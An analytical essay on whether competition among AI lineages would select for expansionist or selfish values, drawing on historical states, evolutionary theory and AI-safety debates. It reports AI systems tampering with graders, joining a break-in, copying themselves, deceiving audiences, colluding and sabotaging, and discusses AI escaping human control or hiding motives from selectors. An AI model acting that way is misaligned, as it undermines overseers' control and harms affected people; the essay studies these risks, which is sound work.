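# How competition among AI systems would differ from competition among historical states

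## What is compared and what selection for expansion would mean

For most of recorded history, the world had many polities (self-governing political units such as city-states, kingdoms, empires and nation-states) and no authority above them. They fought, traded, borrowed one another's methods and sometimes disappeared. Some scholars think this long contest selected for polities that sought to expand, which ended up with most of the influence. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence have applied this idea to AI. If many advanced AI systems compete for long enough with nobody to stop them, the systems whose goals most favor expansion may end up controlling most resources, whatever their makers originally wanted.

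States are an obvious source of evidence because they are among the few large, planning agents on record that compete without a higher authority to police them. Unlike a state, though, an AI system can be copied by anyone with the files and the hardware. Whether the lesson of history carries over depends on whether differences like this one affect what caused the historical outcomes.

Expansionist values give high weight to gaining territory, resources or influence. Restrained values can be satisfied without continual growth, or forbid some ways of growing, such as conquest. Selection is a change in how common a trait is because agents with the trait survive, grow or replicate at different rates from agents without it. It requires no plan. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models the two populations evolving together, notes that machines whose behaviour happens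 to support replication can become more common even if none of them intends to reproduce.

### The argument from history

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Polities competed with one another over long periods for territory, resources and influence.
2. In that competition, polities with expansionist values gained ground on polities with restrained ones.
3. Advanced AI systems will also compete with one another for resources and influence.
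4. So expansionist values will spread among AI systems.

The fourth step follows from the other three only if we also assume that whatever made expansionist polities gain ground will be present among AI systems.

The best-known case for the first two premises is a thought experiment in Schmookler's 1984 book *The Parable of the Tribes*. Several tribes live within reach of one another, and all but one choose peace. The remaining tribe wants conquest, and each of its neighbours faces one of four outcomes. One fights, loses and dies out. Another loses and has to serve the conqueror. A third flees to poor land and leaves its old territory behind. A fourth defends itself successfully, but only by organising and arming itself much as the aggressor does. In all four cases, the aggressor's way of life, or something close to it, spreads to more territory.

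A parable proves little about how often this happened. The political scientist Rendall (2022) gives a more careful version in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*. He points out that survival is easy for modern states, since even Norway, Niger and North Korea manage it. Staying a great power is hard, and the states that do it tend to behave as if they were maximising their influence. Sweden dropped out of the great-power contest after the seventeenth century and enjoyed three centuries of relative calm. Prussia stayed in, gained great influence, and led a Germany that twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up partitioned. Prussia did more to shape the continent, even though Sweden fared better by most people's standards.

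So the second premise is plausible only if "gained ground" means gained influence. The matching claim about AI is that restrained systems would control a shrinking share of resources, which could happen even if many of them survived.

The premise also requires that values affected how states fared. Rendall separates material traits such as coal reserves, institutional traits such as the ability to mobilise an army, and volitional traits, meaning what a state wants. Only volitional traits are values. On Rendall's reading, the United States had the means of a great power by the end of the nineteenth century but lacked the will to act like one until the 1940s, while extreme nationalism let Germany and Japan exert more power in the 1930s than their means would suggest. These cases illustrate the claim more than they test it. Rendall also notes that the Soviet Union competed harder than the Western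 democracies did, but from a smaller economic base, and the democracies' greater resources made up for their weaker efforts. An appetite for expansion is one advantage among several, and a productive economy can outweigh it.

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on space-faring civilisations, makes the same argument about AI and the far future. Some values encourage expansion more than others, so the civilisations or AI systems that hold the most territory should tend to have the values that encourage it most. The essay calls this trivially true and says the real uncertainty is how strong the effect is. That seems right, because a tiny advantage for expansionist values would change very little if it lasted only a short time.

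### Four routes by which a trait spreads

The most obvious route is conquest. In one of Schmookler's examples, Rome conquered its weaker neighbours in Italy. A victor can impose its own ways on the people it absorbs.

A polity can also outgrow the others. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15% and moved it from the political margins to a leading diplomatic and military position.

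Imitation by rivals works differently, because a trait can spread even while the state that first had it declines. Modern nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germany copied this nationalism, unified, and then eclipsed France. Rendall calls such imitators "students" and contrasts them with "babies", the offshoots that a state founds. He considers the United States, which began as Britain's offshoot, the only indisputable case of a great power's offshoot becoming a great power. Having imitators has therefore mattered more among states than founding offshoots, but this could easily reverse among AI systems that can duplicate themselves.

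The routes often combine. In Assadi's account, farming fed more people per acre than foraging did, and growing farming populations then tended to win fights over land. Foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and probably few people would have chosen the change if anyone had been able to choose.

The four routes do not spread values equally well. Conquest and growth enlarge the share of the world that the holders of a value control. Imitation may spread only a practice. For example, a tribe can copy its enemy's army without coming to want its enemy's land. Likewise, an AI system that adopts a rival's winning strategy keeps its own aims, but a company that copies the rival's weights (the numbers that store what a trained model has learned) gets the rival's aims as well as its skill.

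### Expansion as an end and as a means

An agent may value expansion as an end, and welcome another province or data centre, even one it has no use for. Or it may value expansion as a means, because more resources would help it get something else it wants, such as safety, converts or happy citizens. Both count as expansionist values, but they would lead to very different futures, because the second kind of agent eventually puts what it has gained to use.

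Expansion as a means and expansion as an end are hard to separate in history. Schmookler thinks societies first fought for room they needed, and that selection then favoured peoples whose hunger for power exceeded their material need. Rendall quotes the younger Moltke, head of the German general staff, who complained in 1911 that without a firmer stand over Morocco his countrymen would make money in peace and "develop into ninnies". Security was plainly not his priority. Other conquerors may hardly have thought of expansion as a goal at all. The Arab empire grew in the seventh century, but the economist Joseph Schumpeter remarked that an Arab warrior of the time, asked why he fought, would have named Allah and the Prophet.

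Selection acts on behaviour, so it can favour agents that value expansion for its own sake over agents that expand for other reasons only if the two behave differently. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* describes how they could behave alike, since agents with other aims may grab territory early to avoid falling behind and pursue those aims later. If any agent can do this without a disadvantage, which AI writers call the strategy-stealing assumption, a world full of expanding AI systems could still contain many different aims. If the time to use resources for other aims never comes, or if never doing so lets an agent expand even slightly faster, selection would favour "locust-like" values, which aim only at growing and consuming as fast as possible.

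### What would count as an AI competitor

Among states, it is usually clear who is competing, but with AI there are at least three candidates, and what we can learn from history depends on which one we choose.

A single model, or a single running copy of it, is a poor counterpart to a state. A running copy may last only as long as one task and usually owns nothing. Two copies of the same model also start with the same values, so a contest between them cannot make any value more common.

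A better candidate is the lineage, meaning an AI system together with the copies, fine-tuned versions (copies that someone has adjusted by further training) and successors that descend from it. Values can differ between lineages and persist within one. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* argues at this level. It treats behaviour that serves human welfare as reducing an AI's immediate reproduction, and concludes that such behaviour survives competition only if it gives the lineage some advantage over lineages that lack it. Unlike a state, though, a lineage has no borders. Two hostile armies could run the same model, and its lineage would do well whichever side won. In this respect a lineage is more like the religions and crops that have spread through warring kingdoms than like the kingdoms themselves.

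The third candidate is a company or state in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive. It quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that ordinary corporations evolve so weakly because they consist of people and so cannot replicate themselves. An automated firm could replicate itself. The essay gives its picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

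An organisation of this kind resembles a polity more than a bare lineage does, because it owns things and can lose them. Its customers can also be another source of expansionist aims. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect states that want more international influence to drive the development of the most powerful AIs, and states that do not put power first to lose influence to those that do. An AI that perfectly obeyed a customer of this kind would do nothing to keep expansionist aims out.

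An AI competitor is a lineage of AI systems, or an organisation that such a lineage largely runs, that controls resources and can win more from rivals or lose what it has. Copying matters most for a lineage spread across many owners, and conquest hardly applies to it, but armies, borders and alliances are all relevant again when the competitor is an automated state.

Present AI systems are a long way from this. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem under layered safety controls. But people chose the task, and people own and allocate the hardware on which such teams run. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but have difficulty when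 they must treat one another as long-lived peers with separate goals. Anthropic's experiments also found collusion and sabotage, so agents already come into conflict, though not yet as parties that hold their own resources.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that a drive to dominate is typical of creatures that had to compete for resources, whereas people still choose among AI systems, which succeed by pleasing their users and so should become submissive. This fairly describes much of the pressure on AI today, but it is weaker as a forecast because some users want to expand, and the pressure would change once AI systems held resources themselves.

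### What a difference can do to the argument

Differences between AI systems and states can strengthen the argument as easily as weaken it, though people often cite them to dismiss the comparison. Assadi suggests that digital minds able to copy and modify themselves could evolve rapidly under uncontrolled competition. An AI lineage might then need far less time to exploit an advantage that took a dynasty centuries to exploit.

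Other differences would weaken selection. *Survival of the Weakest* presents an economic model of conflict between societies with inclusive institutions and societies with extractive ones. It assumes that the extractive society is more likely to win a direct fight. Inclusive societies can still persist in the long run if there are strong outside powers and military technology gives defensive forces an important role. The model concerns institutions, but the lesson extends to values, which under some conditions will not take over even if the societies that hold them win most fights.

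A difference between AI systems and historical states can also remove a check on expansion. The nationalism that raised German and Japanese influence in the 1930s later led, in Rendall's account, to encirclement and defeat. If something about AI kept hostile coalitions from forming in time, a similar rise in influence could occur without the later defeat.

Finally, some differences might end the competition altogether or make it harmless. Assadi names three conditions that could do this: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage so large that each party can ignore its rivals. AI might help bring about the first two, and might then hold values fixed, since a system whose goals had drifted could return to an earlier saved state. Easy copying could therefore speed up selection while competition lasts and preserve the resulting values after it ends.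 One reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* commented that selection for grabby values seems to need many diverse agents competing over a long period, and an early winner would cut that period short.

Six differences and two historical checks bear most directly on the argument:

- A state needs many years to raise and train a new official or soldier, while the owner of a trained AI system can duplicate it as fast as hardware allows.
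- Human heirs absorb their predecessors' values imperfectly, while an exact copy of an AI system begins with the values of the original.
- Rulers have had to govern through subordinates with interests of their own, while an AI system might fill every post with copies of itself.
- Conquering groups may lose their willingness to sacrifice for one another over the generations, and a group of AI copies might not.
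- AI systems could grow and make decisions much faster than governments do.
- States have had trouble proving that they will keep a promise, and AI systems might be able to show rivals how they will act.
- Threatened states have often armed or allied against the strongest power, a response known as balancing, and AI systems might or might not do the same.
- Empires have run into overstretch, the point past which holding more costs more than it yields, and for AI systems that point could lie much further out.

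## Whether states and AI systems undergo natural selection at all

The argument from history treats selection among states and selection among AI systems as the same process. Biologists test for that process using three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin proposed in 1970: members of a population differ from one another, offspring resemble their parents, and the differences affect how many offspring each member leaves. None of these conditions requires genes or living bodies, so a kingdom or a computer program could meet them.

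### Empires as a marginal case

States differ in their goals, as Sweden and Prussia did. They also tend to resemble their earlier selves and the neighbours they imitate, though it is less certain how well their values carry over. They fit natural selection's requirement of reproduction poorly, because they mostly grow or shrink and very few have offspring.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, handle such cases by treating natural selection as a matter of degree. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", whose dimensions measure different ways in which a population can resemble the textbook cases of evolution. One dimension is how accurately traits pass to offspring, and another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most animals are close to the textbook cases. Empires and human societies are marginal,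 because they grow at different rates for reasons connected with their traits but have no clear moments of reproduction.

Growth can spread a value without any reproduction. Suppose two kingdoms each hold half a continent, and only one of them wants more land. If it takes a fifth of its neighbour's territory, the share of the continent under an expansionist ruler rises from 50% to 60%. The Price equation, a general formula for how the average level of a trait changes, covers this case as well as it covers births:

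change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

In this equation, z is the strength of the trait in each polity, w is the factor by which the polity's land grows, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the change in the trait within the polity over the period. Every average weights each polity by its starting share of the land. The covariance term measures whether polities with more of the trait grow faster, and in the example it accounts for the whole rise. The other term measures value drift. If conquerors become less interested in conquest once they are rich, this term is negative and can cancel the gain.

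Growth alone is bad at building complicated traits. Bacteria become resistant to a drug because each generation starts from the survivors of the last and adds new variants. A continent with a handful of great powers has few variants and few rounds of selection, and a royal marriage or a bad harvest can decide a round. So history may show that expansionist states ended up with more land, but it gives little reason to expect the finely adapted selfishness that evolution produced in animals.

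### How AI systems compare

AI systems are closer to animals than states are in one respect. Copying a model's weights is clearly reproduction, and the copy is almost perfect. Models also differ, later ones resemble earlier ones (researchers have begun to measure how closely), and developers make more copies of the successful ones.

In other respects AI systems fit the textbook account of natural selection less well. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal because they multiply without mutating, and exact copies of an AI model have the same limitation. Selection can't act on differences between the copies until somebody changes one of them. When engineers change a model, they often change a lot at once, with some idea of what will happen, and they borrow freely from rivals. Biologists call this borrowing horizontal transmission. The more of it there is, the harder it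 is to say which lineage a trait belongs to, and the weaker natural selection becomes. Germany's borrowed nationalism raises the same problem among states.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Passing Lewontin's test would matter a great deal if selection always pushed in the same direction. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it usually does, and that it will favour selfish AI. The argument has five premises:

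1. There will be many advanced AI agents, and they will differ, because companies, armies and private users will want them for different jobs.
2. New agents will resemble old ones, because developers will copy, adjust or imitate what they already have.
3. Some agents will spread faster than others because of the traits they have.
4. Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own kind at the expense of others. Altruism needs special conditions, such as kinship or the return of favours, and advanced AIs will probably not meet these conditions in their dealings with humans.
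5. Competition will keep people from correcting the result. Companies and governments that insist on close supervision will lose to those that hand more decisions to the most effective agents.

If all five hold, the most influential AI agents will tend to deceive, seek power and ignore moral limits when doing so gives them an advantage. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent never to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so it will usually do a little better. Neither agent needs to be malicious, just as a cuckoo is selfish in Hendrycks's sense without knowing that it harms anyone.

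This claim is about selfishness, whereas the argument from history is about expansion. The two overlap a good deal, since an agent that expands at the expense of others takes resources from them.

### The reply from livestock

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could pass Lewontin's test. They object that the test doesn't specify who or what does the selecting, while the claim that selection produces selfishness comes from cases where nobody was choosing. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and reproduce at different rates, so they pass the test, just as wolves do. But people have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, and an aggressive dog is often killed or kept from breeding. On this view, AI systems are like dogs, because people decide which models to train, release and retire, and will try to weed out any that look deceitful or power-seeking.

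In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen makes a more sweeping version of the reply and argues that we should expect AI to be submissive. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so natural selection has given animals drives that steer them away from danger. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. An AI model does nothing to maintain itself. Staff keep the data centre running, and the model would stop if the power failed. Its makers built it to produce answers for other people, and training strengthens the answers that people like, as a market would, but faster. Heylighen is therefore more worried about chatbots that encourage their users' delusions than about chatbots that want to rule.

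Heylighen's account fits chatbots better than agents that work on long tasks, because the trainers of those agents often reward a score that an agent can reach without doing the task as intended. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites a capability evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of this proves that the agents had a drive for power. But nobody at OpenAI was trying to produce agents that behave this way, so selection by people can produce traits that the people did not want.

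The livestock reply also depends on which traits the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and that an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Such systems would be domesticated without being safe. This is a large concession on the question of expansion, because an ambitious government's perfectly obedient AI would also count as domesticated.

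### When breeding turns into natural selection

Biologists usually distinguish domestic from wild animals by whether people control their reproduction. The distinction is blurry, and house cats are a well-known hard case because most choose their own mates. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestication can make a species worse at living in the wild, but that many domestic species have returned to it anyway. An AI system would go feral in this sense if it started copying itself without anyone's permission. Natural selection would take over only if the copies also varied.

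In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment with nobody in charge. They are far less confident than Boudry that AI will remain under the breeder's control.

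Imperfect control is itself a source of selection. If people try to stop AI systems from replicating and sometimes fail, the systems that replicate will be those with whatever trait let them evade control. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) concedes that such selection is hard to overcome, since after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

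The other reason is that farmers and AI developers select for different traits. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, farmers selected for traits that had no bearing on whether they could control the animals. Giving more milk, for example, does not help a cow escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which would help a system deceive its owners and escape. The comparison with livestock seems weakest to me here, because this problem does not depend on anyone being careless.

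Boudry answered in the same journal that today's AI is still fully domesticated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, responded that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and so will miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models broke into machines to copy themselves. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that breeders have always judged by outward traits, and bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but an AI might work out what it is being tested for, which dogs never did. Boudry and Friederich had already granted that an AI aware of its situation might hide its motives from the people selecting it. They added that it would first need selfish motives, and that these would have to build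 up gradually over many generations of models without anyone noticing.

The two sides agree more on policy than on forecasts. Boudry, for example, supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. It would help to be able to tell when a system falls under such a ban. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable thresholds and to assess the whole system of agents around a model as well as the model itself.

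AI systems that escaped human breeders might not undergo blind selection either. Boudry and Friederich think that very capable AI systems would plan their own evolution rather than put up with such a bumbling process. This planning could keep a lineage's values steady, but it would not stop selection between lineages, because a lineage that preserved its restrained values could still lose ground to one that preserved expansionist values.

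### A model of partial dependence

A long intermediate stage lies between complete human control of AI systems and their complete independence, in which they need people for some things. The November 2026 model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes this stage mathematically. Its basic unit is an AI instance, meaning enough computing power to run one copy of a standard AI model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make more instances.

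In each generation, a shock such as a hardware failure hits every instance at once with probability p. A lineage can restore some of its instances afterwards, and people can restore more. People help an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help.

Self-directed instances multiply faster in normal times if people offer no other reward. But growth compounds, and a lineage that triples nine times and then loses everything ends up with nothing. Selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, and alignment can work like insurance, with a small premium in normal generations and a payout after a shock. When restoration is the only help people give, selection favours this share of aligned behaviour:

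f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

Here a is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by the human capacity to restore it, and f stays between 0 and 1. p/c is the value of the insurance. The next term subtracts for help mistakenly given to self-directed instances, and the last subtracts for self-reliance.

Suppose shocks come in 2% of generations and the service costs 10% of an instance's resources. If people direct their help perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself, selection favours aligned behaviour only 20% of the time. That share falls to zero once the lineage can do about a fifth as much restoring as people can. Even a lineage that cannot restore itself stops being aligned if s drops to about 86%. If people help aligned and unaligned AI equally, selection never favours alignment, however much the AI depends on them.

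The livestock reply applies when people also reward aligned instances in normal times. If the reward is a fraction B of an instance's normal output, selection favours complete alignment whenever B(2s − 1) is at least c. With the same 10% cost and 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Paying customers provide a similar reward today, which may be why compliant AI is so common.

Such arrangements can break down. If resources put into self-repair protect an AI system better than resources put into services to humans, and people offer no reward in normal times, selection abruptly shifts from favouring services to favouring self-repair. If the AI population grows while the amount of human help stays fixed, each system may also receive too little help for it to matter. People may stop directing their help carefully, because checking AI behaviour takes resources and those who skip it can still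 share the benefits. Harsher control may not solve these problems, because very strong penalties can favour evasion over compliance when evaluation is imperfect.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out a case that matters for expansion, in which AI serves one group of people by helping it take things from another.

### The breeders compete too

The companies and states that choose which AI systems to copy also compete with one another, which is the point of Hendrycks's fifth premise. Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would weaken its standards.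 They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has far more uses and its workings are more obscure, but they see no reason for either fact to favour selfishness.

The aviation example is weaker as an answer about expansion. Airline passengers prefer safe planes because their own lives are at risk. When a government wants an AI to help it gain territory, most of the harm would fall on its rivals, who have no say in the purchase. Unless competing states agree to limits, the pressure to put power first would also influence which AI they choose.

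As long as people control which AI systems get copied, expansionist values could spread among AI systems mainly because expansionist companies and states outcompete their rivals and choose AI that serves their aims. This would be the same marginal kind of selection that acted on empires, with few competitors that rarely reproduced. If AI lineages came to control their own copying, selection could act on them directly, and they could reproduce in large numbers.

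## Whether an agent's values affect how well it competes

Selection can favour expansionist values only if they help an agent win. If a restrained AI system grows as fast as an expansionist one, each keeps its share of the world's resources, and the covariance between values and growth in the Price equation is zero. Among historical states, values did affect growth, because rulers depended on what thousands of other people believed.

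### Why values mattered among polities

Sparta's ideas about honour gave it excellent soldiers but eventually left it with too few. Its citizens trained for war and considered trade and manual work beneath them. A man who could not pay for his share of the common meals lost his citizenship, and Sparta rarely granted citizenship to outsiders. Herodotus put the number of citizen men at about 8,000 in 480 BC. A century and a half later, Aristotle wrote that there were fewer than 1,000, on land that he thought could support 30,000 infantry.

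Religion affected taxation. The early caliphs charged non-Muslims a poll tax, so the treasury lost money with each conversion to Islam, and some governors kept taxing converts. Umar II, who became caliph in 717, ordered them to stop. Beliefs about family affected birth rates and were hard to change by law. The emperor Augustus penalised Romans who stayed unmarried or childless, but Tacitus reported a century later that the laws had not made marriage and children more common.

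Even a ruler who saw that a value weakened his state often could not replace it. King Agis IV tried to rebuild Sparta's citizen body in the 240s BC by cancelling debts and redistributing land, and his opponents had him executed.

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes honour, duty and piety as ways for a society to enforce cooperation. They work best when people sincerely hold them, which makes them hard to adopt for a single military campaign. Soldiers who only pretend to care about honour will probably run when they start losing. An AI system, by contrast, might be able to separate its goals from its methods. It could want a world full of gardens and still run its factories and armies exactly as a conqueror would.

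### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano 2019) describes the assumption that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want. If this holds, a group that starts with 1% of the world's resources should end with about 1%, whatever its values.

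The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow the same strategy and always win too. Both players can't win, so no such strategy exists. The proof requires both players to have the same moves available. Similarly, the assumption about AI holds only if an agent's values do not rule out any move it needs to win.

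Many different aims seem to call for the same moves, since an agent needs energy, factories and security whether it wants to make paperclips or make people happy. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) examines this idea mathematically by giving an imaginary agent random goals. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power serves most goals is partly true, but that we often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. The claim predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Agents with different values may therefore act more alike in a contest for the whole world than in ordinary competition for customers or land.

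Power can also be useful to an agent that refuses to take it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of someone who has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad is criticizing the argument that AI systems will seize power from humanity, and scruples are reassuring against that argument. They are less reassuring if AI systems compete and only some have scruples, because that difference could affect which ones win.

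Some evidence suggests that AI systems have preferences of this kind. *Utility Engineering* (2025) scored a set of outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, then compared the scores with language models' preferences. Larger models were strongly averse to coercive power, which requires physical force. This aversion is reassuring while people choose which models to copy, but it could be a handicap in a contest with no rules.

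Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments and did not claim to have proved it. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, objected that people may not understand a rival's complicated strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI that defers to their short-term wishes would repeat their mistakes. Christiano replied that users could wish for flexible influence and continued control over it, and leave the planning to the AI. He accepted that people who care less than their rivals about the distant future will have less influence over it, but thought this might be a one-time loss. Selection would then be much weaker than if the loss recurred and compounded.

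### Wasteful races and real disadvantages

In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith went through ways the assumption could fail. He first set aside races that leave every party worse off. In an arms race, for example, both sides would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. They would agree to disarm if each could trust the other to follow through.

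Such races can waste enormous resources without selecting for anything. If two equal kingdoms each spend a fifth of their income on fortresses, both become poorer and neither gains on the other. In the failures that concern Carlsmith, by contrast, one party's values let it gain on the rest, so it has no reason to sign an agreement that would take its advantage away.

His main example is a race to colonise the universe against an agent with locust-like values. On reaching a new galaxy, the locust burns all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. A coloniser that wanted to fill galaxies with happy people would not do this, nor would one that wanted to fill them with paperclips. Those two could agree to slow down and leave the galaxies intact. Neither could make this deal with the locust, which has no other use for a galaxy and likes burning it.

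### How much faster the locust would have to be

Suppose two colonisers start a distance D apart, spread in every direction, and each keeps whatever it reaches first, though whether they could defend it is a separate question. If one is faster by a small fraction e, the slower one gets a ball of space roughly D/e across, and the faster one gets everything outside it, which is almost all the space they colonise. If they start 10 light-years apart and one is 1% faster, the ball is about 1,000 light-years across, or about a hundredth of the width of our galaxy.

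A smaller speed advantage can barely change the result, because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the limit at about 15 billion light-years. If one coloniser is faster by one part in a trillion, the ball of space that the slower one would reach first is far larger than the region either can reach, so they split that region about evenly. The slower coloniser's share falls from a half to a little under a third if it is about one part in three billion slower. If the two start in neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, its share falls that far only when it is about one part in 12,000 slower.

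Merely having another aim would probably be a smaller disadvantage than this. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a self-copying probe would have to carry huge stores of technical knowledge anyway. He guessed that instructions for creating good lives later might add a billionth to its data and slow it by about a trillionth. A coloniser with such instructions could also burn galaxies early on, when this would gain it more galaxies than it destroyed. It would stop near the end of the race, when there was little left to gain.

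The locust's advantage therefore depends on how much speed it can still buy after other colonisers would stop paying for it. Sandberg derives a simple formula for this. If a civilisation makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and perfectly converts the rest into energy to launch them, their speed as a fraction of the speed of light is

v/c = √(1 − f²)

Turning half of the mass into probes gives 87% of light speed. Turning a tenth of it into probes gives 99.5%, and a hundredth gives 99.995%. Beyond 99.5%, more fuel can add less than half a per cent of light speed. That gain would still be decisive between colonisers that started as neighbours, if the locust could get it and its rival could not or would not.

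Sandberg thinks that other limits would apply first. At very high speeds, a grain of dust can destroy a probe, and interstellar gas acts like a beam of radiation. If every competitor has enough resources to reach the limit these hazards set, burning another galaxy gains very little. Sandberg concludes that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with the size of the region reached. Among groups with mature technology that start from the same place and time, the one with the most resources wins unless a rival surprises it, whatever it plans to do with what it wins. Enormous waste is still possible in this analysis if rivals already at the speed limit launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of success.

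The economist Robin Hanson had reached a less comforting result two decades earlier. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who settle one star system, grow there, and send out seeds to others. If the colonists' values vary enough, colonies act independently, nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, and the process lasts long enough, the colonists at the front will be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. At the leading edge, on average only one of the seeds each system sends out survives to found a new colony.

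The two models differ partly because Hanson's colonists make short trips over many generations, which gives selection many chances to act, while Sandberg's probes make very long trips over few generations. Hanson's colonists also leave large regions of unused resources behind them, so agents with the values that win at the frontier might not end up using most of the resources behind it.

Carlsmith admitted that the locust is a somewhat unfair opponent. Someone who can imagine a rival with any possible values can usually find one with an advantage, but some process has to create a real rival. Nobody seems to be building locusts on purpose, although selection might still produce them gradually.

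### Scruples and other handicaps

Moral constraints are a more familiar disadvantage, since a paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie and steal when a good agent is not. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Telling the models to stay truthful did not prevent this.

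Some of those gains may have come from better writing, so they don't cleanly measure how much an agent loses by being honest. Real customers can also stop buying from a seller who deceives them. Suppose a lie raises the profit on one sale by 6%, and a customer who discovers it cancels 20 later purchases. Lying then loses money if customers discover more than about one lie in 330. An honest agent is at a real disadvantage only when lies are very hard to detect or the parties will rarely deal with each other again.

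Millidge argues that competition produces cooperative values, because a group that works together can beat individuals who fight one another. This requires agents to have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. Millidge also doubts that fierce competition leaves only one winner. Many kinds of plankton coexist despite competing hard in a fairly uniform ocean, partly because when one strategy becomes common, others can benefit from specialising in countering it. But Millidge grants that AI systems with enough computing power might work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them. An agent that cooperates only when doing so benefits it would then have an advantage over one that never betrays anyone.

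The winning strategy may do the kind of harm that a good agent wants to prevent. If the fastest way to develop technology involves creating minds that suffer, an agent that cares about suffering has to take a slower route or give up some of what it values. One reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* compared technological maturity to a mountain summit. An agent that refuses the shortest path to the top only has to travel the extra length of the next best one, but it never reaches the top if there is no other path.

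States face a version of this problem if looking after their citizens diverts resources from competition. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI has used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can still preserve citizens' welfare under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. This leaves open how far the result extends when there are many competitors.

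An agent that protects biological humans has a weakness, because a rival could threaten the humans to extract concessions. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have nothing so fragile to protect. This vulnerability is a larger problem than the energy needed to support humans, which might eventually be trivial, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

Carlsmith also suggests that some agents may not care what their successors value. These agents would not need to use resources to prevent value drift, and could release a new model while a more careful rival was still testing one. This advantage might not favour expansionist values for long, though, because the successors that inherit their resources could have quite different aims.

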